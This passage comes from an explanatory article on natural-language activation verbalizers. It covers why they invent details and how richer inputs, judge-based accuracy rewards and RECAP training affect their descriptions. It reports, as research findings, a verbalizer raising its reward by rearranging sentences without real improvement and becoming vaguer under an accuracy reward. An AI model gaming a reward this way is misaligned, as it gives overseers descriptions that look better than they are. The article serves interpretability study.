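| Image vectors altered according to attention | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A stronger contrast magnifies each method's effect, so it helped the two methods that rarely added errors and hurt the other two. The misleading instruction worked less reliably on other models and lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%. Only the two methods that alter image vectors improved accuracy on all four models in this test, and Bendre and colleagues did not study the better of the two. Picking from five options is also easier to control than writing a caption, where changing one word affects everything after it.

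These results cast doubt on contrastive decoding as a general remedy for invented details. The method requires a second run that keeps the prior but removes the evidence, and such a run is hard to build. It also requires a reason to think the decoder relies too much on its prior. None of these studies tested an activation verbalizer.

### Giving the verbalizer more to read

When information is missing, the direct remedy is to give the decoder a richer latent. An ordinary NLA describes one activation from one layer, but the target model may hold the missing detail at another layer or an earlier word.

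Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this when they applied their NLA for Qwen3-8B to models trained to hint at a secret word. For six of the words, the descriptions revealed the secret more reliably when the verbalizer received an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had been trained only on activations from layer 24.

They therefore gave a new verbalizer the activations from 28 layers at once. Another version also received a vector that combined activations from all earlier positions in the text. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the layer 24 activation.

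The extra layers helped the verbalizer find those six secret words. They also helped it name concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations at layer 12, which is less surprising because the new verbalizer can read layers closer to that one. Adding earlier positions made the descriptions more useful for guessing when a book was written. Most other scores stayed about the same. None of the changes improved scores on the tests of detecting whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer and guessing the age of a blog's author.

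Bazzani and Mossing suggest the activations may contain little information about those two things. Even when they do, describing it may not help reconstruct layer 24, so training may not reward it. A richer latent can therefore supply the missing information without the decoder using it.

Access to neighboring words also leads the verbalizer to copy the text. When it received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. The quotations are accurate, but a user who already has the text learns little from them. Copying also makes a high reconstruction score easier to reach. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA.

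Describing every token of a long conversation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried averaging activations over several positions. The best latent depends on what the reader wants to find. When 16 positions are averaged, a signal that appears at only one of them keeps a sixteenth of its weight, and the descriptions revealed secret words less often as the window grew. But signs that the model had made up a fact became more common in the descriptions until the window extended beyond the made-up passage.

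### Rewarding accurate claims

Since reconstruction doesn't reliably penalize false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward that does. They trained their NLA for 500 iterations in the usual way, then for 50 more with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge reads the text up to the activation's position, along with four possible continuations, and scores each description from 1 to 9. Under its instructions, specific, correct claims earn high credit, vague claims that are technically true earn almost none, and wrong details lower the score heavily. Claims the judge can't check don't affect the score.

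Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The same judge model also measured this accuracy, so some of the gain could come from the verbalizer learning that judge's preferences. Claude also scored vagueness, which rose from 3.2 to 3.6. The verbalizer became less likely to name concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, though the other scores didn't fall noticeably.

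That loss may arise because the judge is given only the text and its likely continuations. If the researchers add the concept of the ocean to activations from a text about taxes, a description that mentions the ocean is accurate about the activation, but the judge would mark it wrong. Training never included such cases, but it did teach the verbalizer to favor claims that fit the text. This is a serious drawback because people use NLAs partly to find thoughts that the text doesn't reveal.

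The reward also doesn't separate supported claims from lucky guesses. If Sejong is right for 70% of the passages with a given latent, and a wrong name lowers the reward as much as a right one raises it, the verbalizer gets the most reward on average by naming Sejong every time. The judge can't detect that the name came from the prior.

In an earlier attempt, Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training. False claims became less common, but apparently because the descriptions had become vaguer and more hedged, so they shortened the reward phase to 50 iterations. One of their examples is a text about a university's Korean language program. The text mentions Cornell gift cards for a contest winner and breaks off after "would like to raise awareness of".

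The ordinary NLA's description gets the subject right, but it places the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago and adds lunches meant to draw Korean students from China into Korean classes. The text mentions neither university and no such lunches. The description from the NLA with the accuracy reward refers to an academic event about Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting". It names no university, which avoids both errors but also leaves out Cornell, and it misquotes the ending as "highlight the awareness of".

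This is an improvement if the activation encodes only that the event takes place at a university, because the vaguer description is then accurate. If the activation encodes Cornell, the verbalizer has learned to omit a detail it should have learned to read. Researchers could check by training a classifier to identify the university from such activations. Omitting a name is probably easier to learn than reading it correctly, which would explain why longer training made the descriptions vague even though the judge gave vague claims almost no credit.

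An unreviewed forum post claims success with a simpler reward, based on the share of names and numbers in a description that appear word for word in the source text. On one Qwen model, that share reportedly rose from 12% to 42% over 800 training steps with almost no change in FVE. This reward takes little compute, but a description that names the right person and says something false about them could still score well.

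### Changing the model that is being described

Another approach is to train the target model so that its activations keep the details we want to read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* calls its version RECAP. During training, simple linear classifiers read the model's activations at one layer and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. The model minimizes

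language modeling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. It therefore learns to keep these facts in a form that a simple classifier can find.

This worked almost perfectly in artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates. New classifiers recovered all of the chosen facts, and a newly trained NLA stated them correctly. The language modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token. The classifiers recovered nothing about facts that came after the activation's position in the text, since the model hadn't processed them yet.

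The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, the verbalizer was right 44% of the time when it claimed that one of them was present, compared with 6% for a model without this training. It mentioned 29% of the words that were present, up from 7%. A new classifier that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time, so the activations held information that the verbalizer did not use.

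Keeping 64 words readable raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. Keeping 512 readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which makes the correct next token 13% to 18% less probable on average. The benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place, and it doesn't extend to words outside the chosen set.

The same paper tried to improve the verbalizer alone by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement, because the verbalizer had mostly rearranged its sentences. This is consistent with Bazzani and Mossing's result, since their judge rewarded claims for being true of the text, not for affecting the reconstruction.

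RECAP can't help explain a model that is already trained, because it works by changing the model's training. It also ensures only that a fact is stored, not that the model uses it. When the researcher replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed. A description could therefore accurately report what an activation holds and still mislead a reader about why the model acted as it did.

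### Specific or true

A decoder can make fewer false claims only by claiming less, unless the latent improves or the decoder gets better at reading it. With our four kings in the same proportions as before, it could write any of these.

| Description of the king | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Sejong | 50% |
| Sejong or Yeongjo | 70% |
| Sejong, Yeongjo or Jeongjo | 90% |
| A Korean king | 100% |

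The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers. An investigator looking for leads might accept many wrong names to get a few right ones. Someone who plans to quote the description as evidence should prefer "a Korean king".

More information in the latent gives the decoder better options. If the latent also records that the passage is set after 1600, only Yeongjo and Jeongjo remain, so the decoder can write "Yeongjo or Jeongjo", which is more specific than "a Korean king" and still certain to be true. A reward for accuracy can only change which of the answers already in the table the decoder chooses.

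### A decoder that marks its guesses

A decoder could avoid part of this trade-off by keeping the specific name and marking it as a guess, as in "a Korean king, possibly Sejong". To do this well, it would need an estimate of how often such a claim is true. Entropy could be a starting point because van der Poel and colleagues found that it tends to be higher where an invention begins. But a decoder that gives Sejong a 97% probability from its prior alone has very low entropy, so it would leave the guess unmarked.

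Training would have to reward honest estimates. Suppose a decoder states a confidence q with each name, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if the name is right and q² if it is wrong. For a name that is right half the time, the average penalty is 0.5 at full confidence and 0.25 at 50% confidence, the lowest possible. A decoder that added "likely" to everything would do badly under this rule because the penalty depends on whether its confidence matches the facts.

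A reader still couldn't tell from the decoder's confidence alone where the name came from. The decoder would need to report its probability for the claim both with and without the latent, as in "Sejong, 50%, up from 5%". Getting the 5% right requires a good estimate of the prior, which visual contrastive decoding lacks.

An independent classifier could supply some of the marks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested this by flagging any claim that a confident classifier contradicted. In the artificial scenes, every flag was correct. But on an ordinary model, the classifiers were rarely confident enough to flag a claim, and they caught only 27 of 733 false claims. After RECAP training, they could check every claim about the chosen facts. Someone has to choose those facts in advance, so the method wouldn't cover an unexpected detail such as the white jacket.

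A mark on one claim would also have to carry over to the claims that depend on it. A system that checked each word separately would mark an invented "Jungjong" but pass the "sixteenth century" that follows from it.
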